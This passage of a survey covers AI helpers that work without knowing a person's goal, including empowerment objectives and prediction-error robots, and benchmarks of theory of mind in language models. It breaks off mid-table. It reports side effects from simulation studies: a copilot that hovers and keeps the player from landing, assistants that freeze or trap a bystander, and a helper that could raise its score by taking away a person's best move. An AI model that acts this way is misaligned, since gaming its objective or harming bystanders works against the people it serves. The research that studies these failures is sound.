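The act-or-wait calculation assumes that the person wants A or B. If they actually want C, which lies behind B, every step towards C is also a step towards B. For a helper that began with equal probabilities, two such steps would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.98. C isn't on the helper's list, and the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so the helper becomes confident in a goal the person doesn't have. It won't ask the person what they want, because it calculates that it would learn little from the answer.

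A helper can sometimes detect that the person's goal is missing from its set. If none of its goals explains what the person is doing, it should lose confidence and hold back, as Lazarski and Fisac note. But this works only when the behaviour looks odd, and walking towards C looks just like walking towards B. A larger set of goals makes the problem less common. AssistanceZero's set includes almost any arrangement of blocks in its world, although the network's estimates of which arrangements are likely come only from houses.

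Even the largest of these sets leaves out some wishes. In both the household benchmarks and the Minecraft game, a goal describes only how things should end up, not who puts them there. These helpers therefore can't represent the aeroplane builder's wish to do the building, and can't infer it however long they watch. Neither setting lets the helper ask about such a wish or the person express it in words.

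## Helping without a known goal

A helper that only cleared the table, opened the drawers and put the tools within reach would not need to know that the builder was making an aeroplane. Several groups have built helpers on this principle, which work out what a person is able to do without inferring what they want.

The principle also suggests where a machine's motive to help could come from. In assistance games, the helper shares the person's reward by definition. Designers could instead reward a machine for each good deed, but they would have to list the deeds in advance, and toddlers help without a list or a reward. To do the same, a machine needs a general objective that leads it to help even in situations nobody planned for. Researchers have tried two such objectives. Most build machines that try to increase what the other agent can do, while a smaller group builds robots that try to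 reduce the mismatch between what they predict someone will do and what happens.

### Measuring what someone can do

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future situation. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about where it ends up:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

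s is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, and S′ is the situation afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is an observer's uncertainty about S′ before learning the actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

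In a deterministic world, actions determine the outcome, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all reachable situations are equally likely, and then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. Suppose a person can reach 4 cells of a grid within a few steps, and 12 if someone opens a door. Opening the door raises their empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. A second door to the same cells would add nothing. Each doubling of the number of reachable cells adds one bit, so going from 1 cell to 2 adds as much as going from 12 to 24.

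A person has less empowerment when the effects of their actions are partly random. A reliable light switch gives them 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of what they intended 11 per cent of the time, they have only 0.5 bits. If it does so half the time, they have none, even though the light can still end up on or off.

### Three versions of the idea

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method, Assistance via Empowerment. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) replaced empowerment with simpler measures of another agent's choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposed Empowerment via Successor Representations, which measures how much influence a person's usual actions have.

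| | Du and colleagues | Franzmeyer and colleagues | Myers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper tries to increase | The number or spread of situations that random actions could lead to | The variety of the other agent's future states or next actions | The influence of the other agent's usual actions on later states |
| What it needs | A simulator and the other agent's possible actions | Observations of how states change; in the larger tests, the other agent's policy | Practice with the other agent and a record of its actions |
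| Where it was tested | Grid with blocks; Lunar Lander | Grid with a door; foraging; tag | Grid with up to ten blocks; Overcooked |
| Real people | 20 | None | None |

Du and colleagues first used a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the person's goal. It samples 1,000 random sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The table compares this assistant with helpers that infer the goal, in the version where four blocks surround the person.

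| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither of them the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that increases empowerment would remove that block, but this assistant was slower because it opened routes the person didn't need.

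The same team then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot program could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so during training the copilot simulated ten random flights from each position and received a bonus based on how widely they spread. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. They also felt more in control, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

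The study doesn't test empowerment alone, because both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the site, although neither could see where it was. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing at all, because a spacecraft has many more possible futures in the air than on the ground.

### Choices instead of control

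Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator. They defined three measures of choice for the agent being helped, which they call the leader. Discrete choice counts the states the leader can reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, and immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

Entropic choice is the first term of the empowerment formula, calculated for the leader's own policy. In a deterministic world, it equals the empowerment that this policy achieves. When outcomes are partly random, it also counts the randomness as choice, so a switch that works at random still scores a full bit.

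How well the helper does depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor that the leader could enter unaided. Helpers that looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later steps opened the door and kept out of the corridor. Some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the corridor, because the leader would have few choices inside it. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and none worked in both grids.

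In a foraging game studied by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader could collect an apple only when a partner stood on another side of it. A helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice became nearly as useful as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers trained this way protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas the leader is caught only occasionally.

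In both games, however, they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which nobody has for a real person. The measure is also highest when the leader is undecided and low when the leader sees one obviously best move, so a helper could raise the score by taking that move away.

### Favouring what the person is likely to seek

Full empowerment counts every state a person could reach, including those they never visit. Myers and colleagues use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum from the formula and calculates the information under the person's actual behaviour:

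Effective empowerment = expected sum of γᵗ I(aᴴₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aᴴₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. As in an assistance game, γ makes later steps count for less.

Suppose a hallway leads to a kitchen, a study and a locked garage. Unlocking the garage raises full empowerment from 1 bit to about 1.6. But if the person goes to the kitchen and the study equally often and would ignore the garage even if it were open, their effective empowerment stays at 1 bit. The helper therefore gains nothing by unlocking it. If the study door were blocked, clearing it would raise effective empowerment from 0 bits to 1. The method thus directs help towards states the person is likely to seek.

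Someone who always goes to the kitchen has zero effective empowerment in that hallway, however easy the helper makes the trip, because an action that never varies carries no information.

The method estimates the measure from experience:

1. It records the situation, both agents' actions and a later state.
2. It trains networks to pick out the true later state from a set of others, once with the person's action as a clue and once without.
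3. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action changed the probability of that state. If the action doubled it, the difference is one bit.
4. The helper receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error.

The table shows average scores in three Overcooked kitchens, where the partner was a network trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
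|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three layouts, but neither of the other two methods clearly beat a random helper in any of them. In the coordination ring, the helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. This follows the partner's lead but may not be the quickest way to make soup.

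Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward a person can expect on average, if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that a person's rewards are drawn evenly across all states. The second assumption fits poorly with the method, whose advantage depends on people seeking some states more than others.

### Assistants that stop at a decision

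In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The team trained their model to write only the predictable code and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

To make each training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point, and a language model given only the code so far estimates the probability of each following piece. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three have a total probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.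 Predictable text carries little information about what the program will do, so a programmer loses little influence by leaving it to the assistant.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
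| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People may simply have liked being interrupted less, since the trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions. Tests with a simulated programmer count somewhat against this explanation, because the trained assistant led to more correct programs than versions limited to ten or twenty pieces of text. People ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. The method also doesn't measure what the programmer can do afterwards, and assumes that leaving the decisions to them is enough.

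Researchers have so far applied empowerment to chat assistants mainly as a standard for judging them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether an assistant guides a student towards an answer without giving it away, and relates this to empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined preference models, which score an assistant's replies during training. On 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies, a preference model sometimes scored such replies above available alternatives. The study suggests that people's short-term preferences may be the cause and proposes adding empowerment as a training signal.

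### Options nobody wants

Empowerment measures how much influence a person has over what happens, regardless of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose broad influence over things that matter to no goal, even when it could have let the person reach every goal they might have. For example, suppose all a person could want is to enter one of four rooms, and the assistant can install either a panel with ten lamp switches or a panel that opens any one of the rooms. The lamp panel gives 2¹⁰ possible patterns, or 10 bits, while the room panel gives 2 bits. The assistant would therefore install the lamp panel, even though it should install the room panel.

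Empowerment would also stay the same if someone rewired the second panel so that every button opened the wrong door. The person could learn the new wiring, but until then they would never get where they wanted to go. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment correlated with the ability to attain goals, but the measures they compared agreed on the best state only about half the time.

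Effective empowerment leaves out lamps that nobody touches, but it does not solve the related problem that people often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely, a choice they say an assistant should not obstruct. The hovering copilot made the same mistake on a small scale, since the goal of the game was to land.

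Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back without asking which one a person has. Their measure of a person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers many goals g that people might have. C(g) is the probability that this person would reach g if they tried, reduced for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable success. With ζ at 2, two goals that are certain to succeed give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. A rewired panel now scores badly, because the person would try to reach the kitchen and fail.

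The drawback is that someone has to supply the goals and a model of how people pursue them. Heitzig and Potham suggest extracting general human goals from language models. This is easier than guessing what one person wants now, but the objective still gives no weight to a goal missing from the collection. Their work is theoretical, and in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they said only that such an objective might be beneficial and safer than one based directly on utility.

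### One person's gain, another's loss

Helping one person may leave another with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with boxes and walls. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, and then measured the bystander's empowerment. Each row of the table shows how often, across 100 layouts, the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

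| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Neither objective refers to the bystander, so the harm was a side effect. Some assistants parked on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. Goal-inferring assistants often froze the bystander when it moved near the user, possibly because its movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have removed the incentive to freeze it.

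One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A plain sum also treats some unfair trades as neutral. If the user goes from 12 reachable cells to 24 and the bystander from 4 to 2, one gains a bit and the other loses a bit, so the total is the same. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have little:

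P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly inequality counts. If each cell is a goal the person can certainly reach and ξ is 1, this trade lowers P from about 1.6 to 0.9, so the assistant should not make it. The formula makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to choose ξ and whom to include.

### Finishing what someone else started

A robot can also help without any measure of the other agent's options. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014), in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, proposed that infants help because an unfinished action leaves a gap between what they predicted and what they see, and acting closes the gap. Their program watches completed actions, such as taking a ball from a table and putting it in a box, and counts which step follows which. When a person stops partway, it calculates

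PE = P · (1 − e^(−O)) · (1 − e^(T − t))

P is the probability of the most likely next step, O is how often the program has seen that step, T is how long the current step usually lasts, and t is how long it has lasted so far. The error is zero until t exceeds T. Once the error passes 0.6, the program carries out the predicted step itself.

Suppose the next step has a probability of 0.9 and the program has seen it three times. The error passes 0.6 about 1.2 seconds after the person should have moved on. If the program has seen the step only once, the error cannot exceed 0.57, so the program does nothing.

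Baraglia and colleagues tested the program on symbolic descriptions of failed actions after different amounts of training. With the most training, it acted in 55 per cent of cases but helped in only 19 per cent. In four-fifths of the cases where it acted without helping, the program predicted the next step correctly, but that step wasn't what the person needed. For instance, when someone can't reach a ball, the next step is to grasp it, but a robot that grasps the ball and keeps it has not helped.

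*Predictive learning* (Nagai, 2019) describes the same approach in a physical robot that had learned to push a toy car. When a person stretched towards the car and could not reach it, the prediction error rose and the robot pushed the car for them. The robot did not distinguish its own unfinished actions from someone else's, so if the person had been trying to pull the car closer, it would have pulled the car towards itself.

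Nagai argues that infants' first helpful acts have the same source and only look as if the infant intends to help. This would explain why toddlers help strangers without a reward or a request, and why reaching is among the first problems they help with, since a reach is easy to predict. It also fits Warneken and Tomasello's controls. When a man throws a marker down on purpose, his action is finished, so there is nothing for the child to complete.

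In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* (Kenward and Gredebäck, 2013), infants sometimes lifted a ball-shaped agent over a barrier, and did so more often than in a control condition. The study concludes that infants can help without matching another's movements to their own body. Baraglia and colleagues cite this finding against explanations based on empathy, but it is also a problem for Nagai's robot, which relies on matching other people's actions to its own. Predicting where things will end up would avoid the problem, and the team turned to this approach in *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*. *Affordance-based altruistic robotic architecture for human–robot collaboration* makes a similar proposal for a humanoid robot, which uses the actions that objects allow to narrow down what a person may be doing.

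The theory also has to explain why an infant would act instead of improving its prediction, which Nagai describes as another way to reduce prediction error. An infant who learned that a clumsy man always drops things would no longer be surprised and, under this theory, would stop helping him, even though he needs help more than most people.

### Whether built-in helping is spontaneous

Nobody asks these machines for help, but whether their help is unrewarded depends on what counts as a reward. During training, helpers that increase empowerment or choice earn a reward whenever the other agent has more options, so their help is not strictly unrewarded. But evolution may have shaped toddlers' readiness to help in a comparable way, and people don't conclude that toddlers help for a reward. After training, a machine can open a door without receiving a reward. A built-in objective therefore doesn't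 by itself prevent the help from being spontaneous.

The helpers' motives are a greater difficulty. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe altruism as behaviour intended to benefit others, sometimes to the actor's disadvantage, but their helpers have almost nothing of their own to give up. Nagai considers two motives for infants' helping: pleasing the other person and completing that person's unfinished goal. The prediction-error robots fit only the second, and the empowerment helpers fit neither because they represent no feelings and no goal.

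The two kinds of helper should behave differently. A man can do more with a marker in his hand than with one on the floor, so a helper that increases empowerment would probably return it even if he had thrown it away on purpose. A robot that reduces prediction error should leave a deliberately thrown marker on the floor, but if he drops it by accident, the robot may pick it up and keep it. Toddlers tend to leave the marker if he threw it and hand it back if he dropped it. Baraglia and colleagues modelled their experiment on the toddler studies but reported results only for failed actions, so even their program has not been tested on the comparison between deliberate and accidental actions that made the toddlers' help convincing.

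## How vision-language models do at watching and helping

Designers gave the helpers described so far their motive and most of their method. Vision-language models learn mainly from text and images, and nobody designed them to infer goals or hand over dropped markers. They may have learned some of these abilities because people often write about what others want, believe and do. Researchers first tested for these abilities using written stories.

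### Early passes on written tests

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski opened the debate over theory of mind in language models in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests from child psychology without being trained for them. In one type of test, someone in a story finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what that person thinks is inside. These results made theory of mind look like a by-product of learning language.

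Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, was stricter. To solve a task, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly, covering the false-belief story, similar stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of each. GPT-3.5 now solved 20 per cent of the 40 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-olds. On a later test, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, again fell to slightly above chance.

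Test designers often make questions harder by nesting beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), You, Wang and colleagues point out that such a question is easy if all four watched the cake's last move together, because that one event determines the answer at every layer. They split the question into what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on, and find the latest event that determines the answer to each part. They call the number of different events the question's effective order. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test from 2023, only 2.5 per cent of four-layer questions had an effective order of four, and for 85 per cent the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

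You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to four models in September 2026. The models had to answer directly.

| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
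| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot, they answered a third of them correctly overall and only about 9 per cent of those with four or five layers, although they could not reread the stories. The first column matters most for a helper, because finding someone's lost keys rarely takes more than one layer. Three of the four models got more than a quarter of the questions in that column wrong.

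Reasoning before answering helps, but splitting the work between a model and a separate program helps more. On the questions written as stories, GPT-6 Sol scored 42 per cent at four layers when it reasoned step by step, and 76 per cent when it only recorded who saw what and an ordinary program worked out the answer. LIRAS also benefited from this kind of split, with a language model writing the description and a planner doing the inference.

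### Stating a belief and acting on it

Even a perfect score on such questions would show only that a model can say what someone believes. A helper needs to act correctly on what others believe, which Matthew Riemer and colleagues called functional theory of mind in 2025. They called the ability to say what others believe literal theory of mind, and argued that nearly all existing tests measured this kind.

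SimpleToM tests whether a model can infer what a person knows and predict what that person will do. In one of its stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The first question is whether Mary knows about the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the can or report it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about knowledge and 28.9 per cent of the questions about behaviour.

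Both kinds of question have two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model scored below that on the second kind because it usually predicted that people would act on facts they did not have. A reminder of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2 per cent, so much of the problem was that the model did not use an answer it could already give. Worked examples raised the score to 66.0 per cent but made the model worse at judging whether the character had behaved reasonably. All three models in the study were small, and predicting Mary's behaviour does not show that a model would do anything about the crisps.

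### The block the director cannot see

Psychologists have long used the Director Task to test whether people act on what someone else can see. In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues adapted it for nine leading models from six companies in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. A picture shows three coloured blocks on a table with a figure, the director, on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the right choice is the medium one, because it is the largest the director can see.

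For each of 12 scenes, the models received three separate prompts:

1. Which blocks can the director see?
2. Which block should you move, given the director's instruction?
3. Which blocks can the director see, and which should you move?

The table gives the number of scenes, out of 12, that each model got right.

| Model | Named the visible blocks | Chose the right block | Chose the right block after naming the visible ones |
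|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *All nine* | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

The models named the visible blocks correctly in 71.3 per cent of cases but chose the right block in only 12.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.0 Pro made nearly all of the correct choices. In 77.8 per cent of cases, the models chose the block that the director could not see.

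Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the largest block in the picture became the right answer. All seven models tested on these versions chose correctly in at least 11 of 12 scenes, so poor image recognition or confusion about "largest" does not explain their errors in the original task. Adding a fourth block barely changed the results, which is evidence against the idea that the models had too much to keep track of.

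The last column shows that the 12 per cent understates what some models can do. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from no correct choices to 12 when prompted to name the visible blocks first, and three other models gained at least eight. These models can take the director's view into account but don't do so when they answer straight away. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing. GPT-5.4 got worse at naming the visible blocks when it also had to say which one to move, with 3 scenes right instead of 10.

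Some of the correct answers about visibility may also come from a crude rule. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have treated any partition as blocking the director's view. When the director sat on the model's side, the partition hid nothing, but the model named the visible blocks correctly in only 7 scenes. It got all 12 right when there was no partition in the picture.

People make the same mistake. In earlier studies, typical adults were about 44 percentage points better at saying what the director could see than at acting on it. The gap was between 59 and 72 points for children and teenagers, and averaged 59 for the nine models. But the gap is a poor measure of maturity, because low scores on both tasks also produce a small gap. Kimi K2.6's gap was 42 points, close to that of adults, because it named the visible blocks correctly in only 5 scenes and never chose the right block.

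Asking for the missing step doesn't always work when the model has to act and not just pick an answer. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which box held it and had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. Telling the models to reason about the partner's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour in the intended direction. Most of the models could not even produce consistent signals. All of them were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

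### Describing silent triangles

The same nine models described twelve short silent animations of two triangles, a set that psychologists have used since 2000. In four clips, one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks, for example by coaxing, mocking or deceiving it. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four they drift at random. The researchers asked the models what was happening, without mentioning thoughts or feelings.

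Each description was scored from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the clip. For the clips about influencing another's thoughts, typical adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for fit. The models averaged 2.3 and 0.9, and each scored below the adult averages on both. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest, with 3.1 and 1.4, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest, with 1.0 and 0.2.

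On the chasing clips, the models' average was close to that of typical adults. Those clips are also nearer to what infants have been shown to understand, because the viewer has to infer a goal but not a plan to change someone's mind. The study is therefore weaker evidence that models are worse at inferring goals than its main result suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' average results were closer to a published average for autistic adults than to the average for typical adults. They stress that this is a comparison of averages, not a diagnosis. The resemblance is loose, because the models attributed less intention than the autistic adults did, but their descriptions fitted the clips better.

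The models did not watch the clips. Each clip of about twenty seconds reached them as one picture containing 16 numbered stills, and three tests show how much this may matter:

- **Without the numbers,** no model attributed the most intention to the coaxing and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to the random ones. With the numbers, five of the nine did.
- **With the stills in reverse order,** the average scores of four models hardly changed, so these models made little use of the direction of time.
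- **With real video,** which Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept, descriptions of three clips received scores about 86 per cent similar to those based on the stills.

The three judges that scored the descriptions were also language models. They reproduced the expected scores for 14 published examples, but nobody compared them with human judges on the new descriptions, and human raters produced the adults' averages. A plain prompt may also elicit only a simple description. A model that writes "the small triangle moves away from the large one" may be able to say more about why if asked.

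### Sharing a home with private knowledge

The Director Task requires a model to make only one choice. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models can keep acting on what others know throughout a household task. Two or more agents, each run by a language model, share a simulated home. Each has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in while only another can reach that cabinet, so the first has to recognise that its partner lacks this information and send it in time.

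The benchmark has 300 tasks, half standard and half hard. A task counts as complete when the objects are where they should be, which measures functional theory of mind. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what another agent knows, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in, which measures literal theory of mind. The table gives averages over three runs per task.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
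|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three runs, but they averaged 45.0 per cent on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know without being able to use that information.

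The way the hard tasks were made weakens that conclusion. An AI agent wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples. For the hard set, nine in ten of these examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with eight in ten for the standard set. This steered the agent toward tasks that such models fail to complete, but not toward belief questions that they get wrong. Low completion rates on the hard set show that such tasks exist, but are weak evidence of how often the same models would fail in an ordinary home.

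On the standard tasks, the gap reversed for both Gemini models, whose task completion rates were higher than their accuracy on belief questions, and disappeared for GPT-5.4, which did equally well on both. Six of the seven models did no better at completing tasks on the hard set than on the standard set, yet all seven did much better on the hard set's belief questions, so the two sets differ in more than how hard it is to coordinate.

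Requiring success in all three runs also adds less information than it seems to. The best average on the hard set was 8.3 per cent, and a model with that chance on every task would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 1,750. The steps between the published percentages imply that each set has only about 40 tasks, so such a model would probably not complete any of them in all three runs. Some runs of the last three models also stopped for technical reasons and were counted as failures.

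The designers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when everyone knew everything, so the difficulty comes from the private information. In a sample of 40 failures, 37 came from agents mishandling differences in what each of them knew. One agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the partners who needed to know this to do their part. Another, the only one that knew which table to use, first wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could.

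Recent models look much better in a text-only household test from October 2026. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a benchmark in the tradition of Watch-And-Help. In the test, a model coordinates two agents who have seen different things by giving them jobs and passing on messages. The paper also uses a calendar task, in which five people with partly private calendars have to fit five meetings into sixteen slots. A plan counts as correct if it is the best one given what a particular person knows, even if it would fail in reality.

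| Model | Home: beliefs correct | Home: tasks completed | Calendar: beliefs correct | Calendar: best plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 52.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was better at stating beliefs than at acting on them in one setting, and the reverse in another. With the calendars, it stated every belief correctly but found the best plan in only about two-thirds of cases. Supplying the correct beliefs raised this to between 77 and 81 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in the planning. In the home, it made many errors about beliefs but still completed 95 per cent of the tasks. Many of these errors were the kind that false-belief tests are designed to detect.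 When an agent had seen nothing new and its belief should have stayed the same, Claude got the belief wrong 35.7 per cent of the time.

Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest case of a model that can predict what agents will do but rarely completes tasks that depend on it. When Yin and colleagues told it what each agent believed, it could say where an agent would look for an object 99.1 per cent of the time. With the same information, it completed only 2.5 per cent of the tasks, because in most of them it kept exploring and never gave any agent a job.

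Newer models probably explain only part of the difference from EnactToM, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dates from early 2026, did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. In this test, one model directs both agents, whereas each agent in EnactToM has to work out what to tell the others. Nobody selected this test's tasks for being hard to complete.

### Noticing that someone needs help

In both household tests, somebody gives the agents a goal, whereas Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers had to notice for themselves that the man needed something. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used 590 simulated home scenes to build a benchmark closer to the toddlers' task. In 390 of the scenes, someone has a false belief. For example, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and looks around. The helper should fetch her the apple. In the other 200, someone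 has a goal they have not stated. A person who puts a carrot on a chopping board and starts searching probably wants a knife, and a man in a wheelchair who keeps moving back and forth in front of an obstacle probably wants it out of the way.

The model receives the whole film, or a series of stills from it, and describes what is happening and what the person believes and wants. Its answer ends with a list of the actions it would take, such as "open(fridge)". The main action score is the share of the actions in an annotator's list that also appear in the model's.

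| Who proposed the actions | Share of the annotator's actions matched |
|---|---|
| People | 26.3% |
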